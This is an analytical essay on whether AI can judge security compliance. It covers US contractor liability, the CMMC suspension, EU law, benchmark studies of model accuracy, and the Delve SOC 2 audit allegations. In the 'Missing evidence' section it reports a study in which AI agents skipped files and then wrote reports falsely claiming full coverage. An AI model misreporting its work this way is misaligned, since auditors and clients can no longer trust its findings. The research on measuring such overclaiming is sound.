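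Suppose a contractor's AI platform had produced the perfect score. If an engineer had warned that the platform never examined half of the network, and managers posted the score anyway, the government could argue reckless disregard. Its case would be much weaker if the company had tested the platform carefully and nobody could reasonably have noticed the error. Liability under the Act depends on what people knew or chose not to find out, so a company that used no human judgement might be harder to hold liable than one whose staff had doubts and ignored them. A court could still regard posting an unchecked score as reckless.

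In November 2026 the aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million, without admitting liability, to settle a False Claims Act case over cybersecurity. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) reports that outside consultants had told ILC that dozens of controls were missing. The company's former director of security, who brought the case and will receive $2.35 million, alleged that ILC did nothing about concerns he raised internally. Arnold & Porter counts 17 settlements under the Justice Department's cybersecurity initiative, 11 of which began with whistleblowers. If software did the self-assessment alone, fewer employees would know how the company arrived at its score, and probably fewer could report a false one.

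He also sued Gray Analytics, an accredited CMMC assessment firm that had worked for ILC. The government did not join that claim, and the parties voluntarily dismissed it, so it provides little guidance on when an assessor would be liable.

LOGZONE's case is also limited evidence for personal signatures. The Justice Department announced a payment by the company and did not name any employee who had to contribute to it. LOGZONE posted its score years before CMMC's affirmations took effect, so nobody can tell whether a named affirming official would have been more careful.

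### CMMC since the suspension

*Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, published on 13 July 2026 by the Department of War (the Defense Department's newer name), confirms the suspension of Phase II, which would have made an outside assessment a condition of winning many contracts. The department kept the self-assessments of Phase I and gave a task force 60 days to review the programme. In the meantime, it would enforce NIST SP 800-171 through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments".

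That last phrase seems to conflict with the rules for contracting staff. According to National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation and Seeks Industry Input* (2026), staff cannot require a certification assessment by an outside firm or the government's own assessors, and must remove such requirements from open solicitations. Both can be true if the government no longer makes an assessment a condition of winning work but can still choose a contractor to check. LOGZONE's −170 came from such a check.

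MeriTalk reports that an acquisition memo of 3 September directed contracting officers to remove requirements for third-party assessment and keep the self-assessments. Six days later the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that it was working through more than 1,100 responses from industry, over half of which supported the pause. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports these figures. The respondents included companies that would have paid for the assessments, so their support is better evidence about the cost of assessments than about security. Davies also wanted a more dynamic programme that relied less on assessments at a single point in time.

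Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October. The pause was still in place on 18 November, when a small contractor told Congress that the task force saw clearer marking of sensitive information as the best way to reduce the number of companies that face these costs.

Contractors must still post their scores and make their annual affirmations, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026), although the department has dropped the requirement for an independent assessment. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* (2026) concludes that enforcement now depends more on the accuracy of self-assessments, because a signed affirmation is a representation to the government. A contractor that uses AI to produce its score may have no outside assessor to catch a mistake, but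 its affirming official must still sign.

### Two EU rules with a narrower reach

People sometimes cite two EU laws as general bans on automated decisions. Neither is one, and neither would usually apply to Larkfield's certificate.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems. The Act defines these using certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, and the list does not include judging whether a company meets a security standard. The nearest entry covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, but the Act's recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. Another entry covers AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, which could include some security tools.

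Article 14, on human oversight, requires the maker to design the system so that people can understand its limits, recognise automation bias, override its output and stop it. Apart from a special rule for some biometric identification, it does not require a person to approve each result. The article does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

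Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives individuals the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Larkfield is a company, so it does not have this right when software refuses its certificate. The article has exceptions, including for decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions made with the person's explicit consent.

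The two articles have more effect when a security decision is really about a person.

| Automated decision | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larkfield does not meet a security standard | No | No |
| An engineer loses access to an account for an hour | Usually no | Probably not; the effect is too small |
| An employee is a security threat and loses his job | Probably, as monitoring of workers | Yes, unless a person really decides or an exception applies |
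| A candidate fails an exam for a security qualification | Possibly, as an assessment of learning | Probably, if the qualification matters to the candidate's work |

In the dismissal case, a manager's signature might not be enough to avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By similar reasoning, a manager who always followed the software's threat rating would have trouble arguing that the decision was his.

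### Responsible for a verdict without deciding it

The accountability argument is that a person must decide because software cannot be held responsible in its own right. Customers cannot check a certificate themselves, so they need someone who will answer for it if it is wrong, by paying compensation, losing a licence or explaining the decision to a court. Even sellers of automation accept much of this argument. Help Net Security's *How AI can fix cybersecurity compliance*, an opinion piece written from a vendor's point of view, proposes that AI apply controls, collect evidence and carry out routine repairs, while a human "remains accountable to the auditor for everything the system does".

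If software cannot be held legally responsible for a verdict, someone else must be, but whoever is responsible need not have made the verdict. For example, a haulage company pays for accidents its drivers cause, even though its directors were not driving.

TIC Council's *Quality Infrastructure Framework for the Digitalised World* (2026) distinguishes oversight from accountability. Under it, accountability may rest with "a competent person and/or the accredited TIC organisation", however autonomous the technology is. A certification body could therefore be accountable for a verdict that nobody oversaw.

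A supporter of automation can use this to make a serious objection. Suppose the body that certifies Larkfield lets software make the whole decision, and promises to pay the 900 employers for any loss a wrong certificate causes, whether or not it was careless (strict liability). The employers might be better protected than they are now, since a certificate is not a guarantee and they could otherwise have to prove negligence. The certification body would also have a good reason to test its software, and could keep human reviewers only where they prevented more losses than they cost.

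The law already imposes liability without fault in some cases. Under US contract law, a company that breaks a promise is generally liable even if it took care, so the Navy would not need to prove what LOGZONE's managers knew to claim for breach of contract. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, extend liability without fault to software. Individuals can claim compensation under these rules, mainly for injury, damaged property and lost data, but an employer that lost money because it trusted a certificate could not.

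The objection therefore refutes the claim that responsibility requires a human decision, but it does not change laws that specify who must decide or sign. However much a firm offers to pay, a New York bank needs two signatures, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires people to make the certification decision. Someone who wants to change these rules can still fairly ask for a better reason for them than that they are the law.

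One such reason is that the firm may be unable to pay. Suppose Larkfield's 900 employers have 20 employees each, paid $2,500 a month. A thief who redirected one payment run would take $45 million. If the certification body charged $30,000 for the certificate, and a wrong certificate had a one in a thousand chance of leading to such a theft, the expected loss would be $45,000, more than the whole fee. The body would have to charge far more, buy insurance or cap its liability. It would most likely choose a cap, which would leave the employers with part of the risk. At one in a hundred thousand, the expected loss falls to $450, and the body could afford the promise if an insurer would cover the rare disaster. Whether strict liability can work therefore depends partly on error rates.

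A firm also pays only for errors that someone discovers and can connect to a loss. LOGZONE's perfect score stood for 28 months before the government assessed the company. If a thief enters through a former contractor's account, the employers must show that the certificate should have been refused and that they would have acted differently without it. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness but does not solve these problems. They also apply to human decisions, so they are a stronger reason for independent checks than for a human signature.

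The objection is weakest for authorisation. Liability for a wrong verdict requires that there was a right one, and a decision to accept a risk may have no right answer. Suppose an agency official lets Larkfield's system operate with a known weakness because thousands of people need to be paid, and an attacker later uses that weakness. The decision may still have been reasonable. Compensation would not settle whether the agency should have taken the risk for its employees. This is a reason for a public official to make the choice and defend it, even if software prepared all of the evidence.

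People are still involved when a verdict is fully automated. TIC Council says somebody must be accountable for selecting the model, choosing the data and deciding to deploy it, among other things. At the certification body, a manager would have decided which records the software reads and how many late account closures it allows, and she could take real responsibility for those choices. But nobody would have the chance to look at Larkfield's own case and ask about contractors.

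TIC Council opposes full automation of conformity decisions "in the current state of innovation and adoption" but wants to leave room for it later. Accountability alone cannot justify this position, because the Council allows an organisation to be the accountable party. Doubt about how well the systems perform is a stronger reason, and the Council asks regulators to require independent tests against reference data, with minimum standards that match the risk. The Council wants its members to help define the limit of permissible automation, but they sell expert judgement and so have an interest in where that limit falls. Test results would give regulators a basis for setting the limit without relying on the industry's claims.

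## How accurately AI systems judge compliance

AI language models have scored very differently in published tests of compliance judgement. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether one organisation's written policies covered a list of security requirements, it agreed with human reviewers on 91% of them. When GPT-4.1 judged whether a company had put its security requirements into practice, it agreed with the official answers on 32%. GPT-4.1 is the newer model, so much of the gap is probably due to the different questions.

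### Settings and adequacy

Some requirements can be checked without a language model. For example, a short program can read whether a database is set to encrypt its contents, and it will give the same answer every time. *AspisAI* (2026) describes a framework for checking one set of evidence against several standards. In one example, the evidence satisfies two conditions but shows only 85% coverage because one database awaits an upgrade. The framework reports which condition fell short and which clause requires it, so an assessor can confirm the result quickly. This check works because somebody counted the databases, a step missing from KPMG's encryption example.

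People also have to decide which check applies to which requirement. *AspisAI* links similar requirements in different standards so that one check can serve them all, but only four of the seven links it compared with NIST's own references matched exactly. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (2025) compares several methods on 1,951 real violations of EU data protection law in the code of Android apps. Its formal rules gave repeatable results but handled nuance poorly. Language models did best on single lines of code, and agents (models that work through a task in several steps) did best on whole files.

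Other requirements call for a judgement of adequacy. Larkfield's policy might say that managers review their staff's access "regularly". Whether that is adequate depends on how often they do it, whether they include contractors and what happens when they find a problem. A program can confirm that a review took place in March, and some schemes let fixed-rule checks like this determine a result on their own. But the program cannot confirm that the manager read the list before approving it. The studies below mostly test language models on judgements of adequacy.

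### Written policies and actual practice

*AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) tested models on 1,007 requirements from NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue of security measures. It used the real policies of two organisations, each about 80,000 words long. For each requirement, the model had to decide whether the policies covered it fully, partially or not at all. Two security researchers, with seven and four years' experience, labelled every requirement separately and then settled their differences. Their agreed labels served as the correct answers.

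Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, matched those answers for 91% of requirements at one organisation and 85% at the other. GPT-4o, also from 2024, reached 87% and 80%, and four small models that run on a local computer scored between 35% and 71%. Accuracy depended heavily on the procedure. Saha and Shukla had software select the relevant passages, then had the model choose a label, and asked it to list gaps only if coverage was incomplete. When they gave the same model the policies without selecting passages, its accuracy fell to 55% and 52%.

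The best result still included about 94 wrong findings at one organisation and 152 at the other. Most of the stronger models' errors came from confusing neighbouring labels, such as full and partial coverage. A typical hard case is a policy that requires periodic access reviews but does not specify who performs them or how often. Marking this policy as full coverage hides a gap, while marking a complete policy as partial creates unnecessary work.

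These scores apply only to documents. Larkfield could have an excellent written policy on leavers while a contractor's account stays open for nine days.

*Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (Muth and Margraf, 2026) tested how well AI models judge compliance with IT-Grundschutz, a security method from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) that can lead to an ISO 27001 certificate. The BSI has published a complete example file for an invented manufacturer, RecPlast, with the BSI's own answers for 3,497 requirements. The models had to decide whether RecPlast met each requirement, partly met it, did not meet it or did not need to meet it.

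GPT-4.1, from 2025, was right 32% of the time. GPT-4o mini scored 21% and gpt-oss-120b, an open model, scored 19%. Since the BSI's answer is "yes" for 2,854 of the requirements, a program that always answered "yes" would score 82%, but it would miss all 97 requirements that RecPlast does not meet. GPT-4.1 made the opposite mistake and answered "no" 1,634 times. A client that trusted these answers could spend months repairing controls that already worked.

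Muth and Margraf conclude that the models could find relevant passages but could not distinguish a mention of a security measure from proof that the company had implemented it. Another possible explanation is that the documents may not prove every answer. The BSI invented RecPlast and knew everything about it, while the models had only its documents. A careful human assessor with only those documents might also have refused to mark many requirements as met, and would normally ask the company for more evidence. Muth and Margraf report no human attempt at the same task, so the 32% could reflect poor judgement, insufficient evidence or both.

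### Legal judgements and the missing rule

Models came closer to experts in Marino, Hunter and colleagues' *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test based on the EU AI Act. Each of its 120 short documents describes how an invented AI system satisfies one article of the Act. Three legal experts, from a team of six that included law students, rated each document from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Marino and colleagues compared the median of these three ratings with the rating from each of ten models.

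Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the experts on all but seven documents, and GPT-5 did almost as well. Some other models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54% of the documents higher than the experts did and under 2% lower. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh and critical made it less lenient but made its ratings worse on the other measures. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the documents. The experts generally found them plausible, but a real assessor works with messier files and can question the people who wrote them.

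A high accuracy score does not prove that a model applied the rule. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, gave five models cases from 20 fields, including data protection, finance and cybersecurity, with correct answers taken from enforcement records. They then deleted the rule, replaced it with one from another field, or reversed its obligations by changing "must" to "must not". The four general-purpose models were right 90% to 92% of the time with the real rule, and their accuracy stayed within four percentage points of that without any rule. Across all five models, deleting the rule changed about 5% of verdicts, and reversing it changed 7%.

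Most of the cases were probably easy to decide without the rule. For example, a reader can guess that selling medical records without consent is a violation. But Sadhu and colleagues found that each general-purpose model judged between 94 and 187 cases correctly only when it had the rule, so the models sometimes used the text. Their fifth model, Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to screen harmful content, answered "compliant" almost every time and scored 51%.

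Security standards often differ in details that can't be inferred from general good practice. One scheme might require Larkfield to close accounts on the last working day, while another might allow a week. A model that ignored the supplied text would give the same answer under both. An assessor's firm could easily test for this by changing the deadline in the rule and checking whether the finding changes.

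Supplying the rule can still help. *PrivaCI-Bench* (2025) tests small models on privacy cases. Retrieving the relevant legal text generally gave the best results for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, but did not always help elsewhere. *ReCon* (Negi, Jain and colleagues, 2026) instead had eight small models compare policies with the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002 using only what the models had learned about the standard in training. This saves money for small firms that may not have bought the standard, but the assessor cannot see which version of the rule the model used.

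These scores probably understate what current systems can do, because developers have released stronger models since the tests. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and Sadhu and colleagues used older, smaller models although they published in October 2026. Researchers have tested newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on two parts of an assessor's work, reviewing files and citing evidence, but those tests did not score compliance verdicts.

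### Missing evidence

A model has to open a record to judge it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, including a security audit of a billing service. Each set fit within the amount of text the model could handle at once. The test was lenient because a model got credit for a file if it saw just one line unique to that file.

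The models still skipped at least one file in 68% of reviews. Claude Opus 5 covered every file in 39 of its 100 reviews, GPT-5.6 Sol in 41 and Claude Fable 5 in 47. In 80% of the incomplete reviews, the final report was misleading because it claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap. Reports that falsely claimed full coverage missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of complete reviews.

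Smyth and colleagues used another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to decide what each report claimed, so the figure for misleading reports depends on that model's reading. The figure for skipped files comes from logs of what each system opened. An assessor's firm can likewise compare the log with the list of files instead of relying on the system's own account. This would catch an unopened file but not a record that was never on the list, such as the Larkfield contractor's.

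### Misread scope

Before the models in Muth and Margraf's study could judge whether RecPlast met its requirements, they had to work out what the company owned and which sets of requirements applied. The models found between 44% and 57% of the 134 items in the BSI's inventory, which includes applications, computers and rooms. They also listed items that were not in the inventory, all of which appeared in the company's documents. An auditor interviewed for the study welcomed the extra items because people often overlook things such as internet-connected vacuum cleaners.

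The models also had difficulty matching the items to sets of requirements. Claude 4.5 Haiku made 102 of the 137 correct matches but added 162 wrong ones, and GPT-4.1 assigned requirements to only 16 of 84 items. When a model misses a match, nobody checks the item against those requirements, and the error does not affect the accuracy figure for the requirements that were checked. For example, if software wrongly left out Larkfield's support desk, all its findings on the payroll application could still be correct.

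### Invented references

Models can also give facts or citations that the file does not support. When Muth and Margraf asked how RecPlast's systems depended on one another, the models often listed connections that are common in other companies, such as a web server linked to a particular type of database. Claude 4.5 Haiku found 70% of the real connections, but fewer than half of those it listed were correct.

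The format of the report can make references much easier to check. *EAIR* (2026) compares audit reports on the same 100 sets of records. A reader could trace GPT-5.6 Sol's evidence references 98.8% of the time when the model had a strict report structure, investigation tools and a check before submission, but only 48.3% of the time when it had just a short free-text request. Two models from other companies came within three percentage points of GPT-5.6 Sol when they used the strict format. An untraceable reference may be vague rather than invented, but the assessor cannot use it either way.

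Software can remove some bad references automatically. *Flow-A11y* (2026), which describes a tool that checks whether websites are accessible to disabled people, reports that a filter reduced invalid evidence references in the tool's results from 35 to none. Such a filter would reject a citation of section 9 of Larkfield's access policy if the policy ended at section 8, but it might accept a citation of section 4 even if that section covered only visitors to the office. In Saha and Shukla's study, the software's top-ranked passage was enough to support the finding in only about two thirds of the cases that people reviewed.

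### Varying answers to the same file

Language models can give different answers to the same question. They usually choose words partly at random, but their answers can vary even at "temperature zero", a setting meant to remove that randomness. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) cites a test in which repeated outputs at this setting were identical to the letter only 22% of the time on average. One cause is that a server processes several customers' requests together, and the grouping can change how it rounds numbers.

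*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) found differences in substance, not just wording, between two runs of the same model extracting legal issues from court judgments. The runs overlapped by 78%, compared with 88% for two human experts. For the legal sources cited, the overlap was 73% between runs and 97% between experts. The study tested one model on legal tasks, so the gap may differ for security findings.

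Repeating an assessment also does little to show whether it is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time, such as leaving out contractors. In *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026), models drafted data protection documents several times from the same instructions. When the instructions included no more than a medium amount of context, Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, scored at least 0.90 for consistency, while the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Claude became much more consistent when the instructions included the most context.

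AI providers can also cause variation. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) points out that a provider can replace the model behind a product while the product keeps its name and continues to produce findings. A firm's earlier accuracy tests might then no longer apply.

Variation matters most to Larkfield when a finding is borderline. The software might treat the contractor's late account closure as a single lapse on Monday and a failed control on Thursday. The firm could run the assessment five times and send any split result to an assessor, so that some of the inconsistency would help identify findings that need review.

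A client can also write its evidence in a way that sways the model towards a favourable finding.

### Errors across a whole assessment

Small error rates matter more when an assessment contains many findings. Suppose software assesses Larkfield against 100 requirements and is right on each one 98% of the time, which is better than any model in the studies above. The average assessment would contain two wrong findings. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 findings are right is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. To get every finding right in nine assessments out of ten, the software would need to be about 99.9% accurate on each requirement.

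Larkfield's customers have more reason to worry about failing controls. If five controls are failing and the software catches each one 90% of the time, it catches all five in 59% of assessments (0.9⁵) and misses at least one in the other 41%.

High overall accuracy can hide missed failures. If Larkfield meets 95 of the 100 requirements, software that marks every requirement as met is 95% accurate but misses all five failures. A firm buying compliance software should ask what share of unmet requirements it detects, as well as how accurate it is overall.

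Errors in a real assessment are unlikely to be independent, because one cause can affect several findings. If the list of staff omits contractors, the software may be wrong about closed accounts, access reviews and security training. Independence would also fail if the model tended to accept a policy as proof of practice. Muth and Margraf found that mistakes about how systems depend on one another carried over into later stages. The accuracy on each requirement can stay the same while the results for whole assessments change a great deal:

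| How errors occur | All 100 findings right | At least one of five failures missed | All five failures missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 13% | 41% | 0.001% |
| Always together in the same assessment | 98% | 10% | 10% |
| Spread as evenly as possible across assessments | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Real assessments probably fall between the top two rows. When errors share a cause, more assessments are entirely correct, which is good for most clients, but very bad assessments are also much more common. The software would miss all five of Larkfield's failing controls once in 100,000 assessments if its errors were independent, and once in ten if they always occurred together.

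### Comparison with human assessors

Human assessors make mistakes too, so the shortcomings of AI do not alone show that people do better. Saha and Shukla measured agreement between their two reviewers before the reviewers settled their differences. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76 for one organisation and 0.71 for the other.

These figures allow a rough comparison with the model. If the reviewers used the three labels about as often as they appear in the final answers, they agreed on roughly 86% and 82% of requirements at the two organisations. Where they disagreed, one of them presumably chose the label the pair finally adopted. If so, the average reviewer matched the final answers about 93% and 91% of the time, compared with 91% and 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reviewers had an advantage because they set the final answers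 themselves. On a task limited to reading documents, this 2024 model came close to two experienced people at one organisation and was clearly behind at the other.

Agreement was lower in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026). Two assessors rated the strength of controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and were within one point of each other in 29. Many disagreements were about controls that were documented but could not be confirmed as enforced. The models in Muth and Margraf's study also had trouble with this distinction. Some apparent AI errors may therefore come from requirements that do not specify how much proof is enough.

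The experts in *AIReg-Bench* also disagreed, and in one case gave the same document scores of 1, 5 and 5. Their overall agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with their middle rating was 0.863. These numbers don't show that Gemini was better than the experts, because they come from different formulas and taking the middle of three ratings removes some of each person's bias. Without two of the six experts, one consistently harsh and the other consistently lenient, the experts' agreement would have been 0.786.

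People can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), two analysts agreed completely on what online shops' privacy policies contained. When the researchers checked the cases where a language model's answers differed, they found and corrected human errors. Most accuracy scores use human answers as the standard, so a model's correct answer may count as an error when people missed something.

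None of these studies measures how often the auditors who grant certificates are wrong. *The Need for Standardized Evidence Sampling in CMMC Assessments* (2026) surveys assessors in the US defence programme and argues that they need a common method for choosing evidence, but differences in method don't show how often assessors are wrong. Errors are hard to count because a wrong "met" is usually discovered only if someone attacks the client or examines it again. Government assessors later contradicted LOGZONE's perfect score, but the company had scored itself, so this was not an auditor's error.

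A fair test would have qualified assessors and a current model assess the same client, with known faults planted in both its systems and its documents. Some faults should be discoverable only by asking staff, as with Larkfield's contractor. The researchers would count missed faults, false alarms and hours of work for people alone, the model alone and people using the model. Good results for the model alone would not show how well people using it perform, since they may fail to notice its errors.

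Such a test should also measure whether different assessors miss the same faults. If fifty certification bodies use the same model and it tends to overlook contractors, all their clients could have the same undetected gap. Fifty human assessors might make more mistakes, but a client who changed assessor would be more likely to learn of a fault the first one missed.

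## When a person signs without checking

Any comparison between AI models and human assessors assumes that the humans look at the evidence. In March 2026 an anonymous author alleged that accountants had signed security reports for hundreds of companies without looking at the evidence. Even if the allegation is true, the reports satisfied the rule that only a licensed accounting firm can issue them.

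### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other assessments. Its two founders left MIT in 2023 to build the company, which reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In late December 2025, several hundred of its clients received an anonymous email claiming that Delve had publicly exposed a spreadsheet of links to confidential audit reports, and that the reports were fraudulent.

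An employee of one of these clients then investigated with people from several other clients. In *Delve*, the pseudonymous DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of producing the auditors' conclusions itself and relying on accounting firms that signed whatever it sent them.

Much of the accusation concerns the order of events. In a normal SOC 2 examination, the client describes its system, and the accountant then chooses tests, carries them out and forms an opinion. The leaked drafts had highlighted spaces for the client's signature, a short company description, a network diagram and a chart of key staff. Some clients had not yet filled in these spaces, but according to DeepDelver, their drafts already contained the tests, the results and the auditor's final opinion. An accountant could not have based that opinion on an examination of the system, because the client had not yet described it.

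The post's figure of 493 out of 494 comes from DeepDelver's search of the leaked SOC 2 files for one sentence about security software on staff computers. An ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492 files. These searches show that the files share text from a common source, but they do not measure how similar the whole reports are. Some files were trial runs with company names such as "sdf", so the files cover fewer than 494 real clients.

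Shared results are harder to explain than shared sentences, since two companies with the same control can reasonably describe it in the same words. Of the leaked files, 259 were Type II reports, which cover whether controls worked over a period of months, not just whether they existed on one day. All 259 stated that the accountant could not test the same four controls because the client had no security incidents, made no significant changes to key staff, had no "cyber incidents" and lost no customers.

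If each of these 259 clients independently had a 95% chance of keeping every customer during the period, the chance that all of them did so would be about one in 600,000. Young companies with few customers to lose might do better, but even at 99% each, the chance would be only about 7%.

The result about cyber incidents also didn't match the control beside it, which required the client to hold cybersecurity insurance. An accountant can test that control by asking for the policy, whether or not anyone has attacked the client. Anyone who read the line carefully should have noticed the mismatch.

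The files were drafts, however, and an accountant might have corrected them later. DeepDelver says that the final reports of two named clients matched their drafts except for an added digital signature, and that the same was true of the other companies in the spreadsheet. If so, either the accountants tested everything and agreed with every prepared sentence, or nobody compared those sentences with the clients' circumstances. The four repeated results make the first explanation hard to believe.

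DeepDelver has a reason to blame the supplier, but also admits that their own company knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies, sent customers false answers based on them and lost sales when customers asked for proof. This admission makes the account somewhat more credible.

### Delve's denial

Delve denied the accusations in two statements. The first, *Response to Misleading Claims*, says the company collects information, gives auditors access to it and supplies a draft for the client to edit. It says licensed auditors then test the controls independently, and final reports are "issued solely by independent, licensed auditors, not Delve". Clients can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network.

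About two weeks later, Delve's chief executive apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that it had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik announced that Delve would offer free repeat audits, remove some audit firms from its network and halt "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". He did not concede the fraud, and attributed the anonymous post to an attacker who he said had bought Delve's product under false pretences, copied internal data and used it in a smear campaign.

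The two sides disagree about facts that somebody could check.

| DeepDelver's accusation | Delve's reply | Records that could help settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions | Auditors supply the templates and test controls independently | The accountants' dated work papers |
| Clients received invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place | The minutes are templates that clients must review and change | Directors' calendars and messages |
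| Most connections to other software were forms for uploading screenshots | The product has more than 120 automated integrations | Logs of the data the software collected |

DeepDelver accepts that other firms signed the reports, and the dispute is over whether they examined anything first. Delve's most prominent argument, that independent auditors issue the reports, would not answer the accusation even if true. Its claim that the auditors tested the controls independently would, but neither statement includes a work paper from a completed examination.

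DeepDelver calls the product "practically devoid" of AI and attributes the reports to a template and a script that filled in names, so the case should not be treated as an example of AI judging compliance badly. Kaushik disputes this account, pointing to more than 600 automated tests and to DeepDelver's own statement that an AI tool had answered about 70% of a customer's security questionnaire. DeepDelver had already said that many of those answers were false, because the tool took them from policies describing security measures the company did not have.

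According to the accuser's post, Delve's AI assistant was a stricter assessor than the accountant. More than half the time, the assistant told DeepDelver that the evidence on the platform was insufficient, but the company still passed its audit.

### What has been established since

No court is known to have ruled on whether Delve committed fraud. Mondaq's legal commentary, *The Delve Scandal*, said the matter was still unfolding in spring 2026 and that Delve disputed the claims. The Tech reported in April that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, had quietly dropped it. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that several clients had announced moves to rival platforms. Investors and clients may leave a company to protect their own reputations, so these departures don't show that the allegations are true.

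The allegations also do not show that the clients' systems were insecure. Scape, one of the clients, wrote in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls existed independently of Delve, and that the question was whether anyone had properly verified them. That is a fair distinction, but without a reliable report, Scape's customers have to rely on its own account of its controls.

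IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) identifies independent validation as the safeguard at risk. The risk is greater for a SOC 2 report than for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. A SOC 2 report is not a certification, as Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026) notes, so no certification body reviews the accountant's file before customers receive the report. If the accountant does not check, nobody outside the firm can catch the omission before then.

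### The accountants' warnings

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for SOC 2 examinations, had seen a similar problem before the Delve post appeared. In February 2026 its magazine, Journal of Accountancy, published a warning titled *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. Without naming any vendor, it describes software companies that promise clients a SOC 2 report in weeks or even hours and pass those clients to networks of accounting firms. Marketing for these networks sometimes mentions thousands of reports a year, and members of the institute's SOC 2 working group worried that a few examiners could be signing very large numbers of them. One member said that any five reports from such a firm would be the same apart from the client's logo.

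The concern is plausible. If a firm with five examiners issued 1,000 reports a year, each examiner would have about one and a quarter working days per report. Testing a year of Larkfield's account closures, interviewing its staff and reading its policies could easily take longer.

The people quoted in February mostly work for established firms that compete with the cheap ones, and they acknowledge that their firms face intense pressure on fees. Vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible. Both sides agree that the software has improved evidence gathering. An accountant can now take data directly from a client's systems instead of asking for dozens of screenshots.

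The April warning deals with contracts. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) explains how an agreement between an accountant and a tool provider can weaken the accountant's independence, even if the provider never touches the report. It gives examples such as these:

- the provider sends the accountant a large share of her clients
- the provider sells the software and the examination as a package and sets the examination fee
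- the provider fixes a deadline regardless of how much evidence the accountant needs
- the accountant has to pay the provider for access to evidence
- the accountant promises not to disparage the provider, which could stop her telling the client about a fault in its software

Suppose Larkfield's accountant gets 180 of her 200 clients from the company that makes Larkfield's compliance platform. She finds the contractor's late account closure and realises that the platform never collects contractors' names. Reporting this would be awkward for Larkfield and for the platform's maker, which could send future clients to another accountant. She therefore has a financial reason not to look for such problems, and she would have it even if the platform used no AI.

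The institute's code requires an accountant in this position to identify the threat to her independence, judge how serious it is and apply a safeguard. She could, for example, cap the share of clients she takes from one provider. If no safeguard is enough, she must decline the work. The code also makes her responsible for a vendor's promises about her services, such as a "100% pass rate". DeepDelver claims that Delve told clients it had never failed an audit.

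In May the institute turned to enforcement through peer review, in which US accounting firms that do this kind of work have a selection of it inspected by outside accountants. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) tells reviewers that inspecting one SOC 2 engagement is often not enough. If they see signs of risk, such as unreasonably fast completion, they may need to compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners. Engagements with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests that ignore the client's own risks are "nonconforming", meaning that they materially breach professional standards. From 1 June the institute's staff planned to contact review teams early in the process to help them choose engagements.

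Comparing files addresses a weakness that customers cannot fix. An employer that receives Larkfield's report might read that Larkfield lost no customers during the period and find nothing strange in it. Only someone with several reports would see the same sentence in all of them. Mondaq advises readers to be curious when dozens of organisations all report zero incidents, but a reader with one report has nothing to compare it with. (An employer that left Larkfield that year would know at once that the sentence was false, though Larkfield would have little reason to send it the report.)

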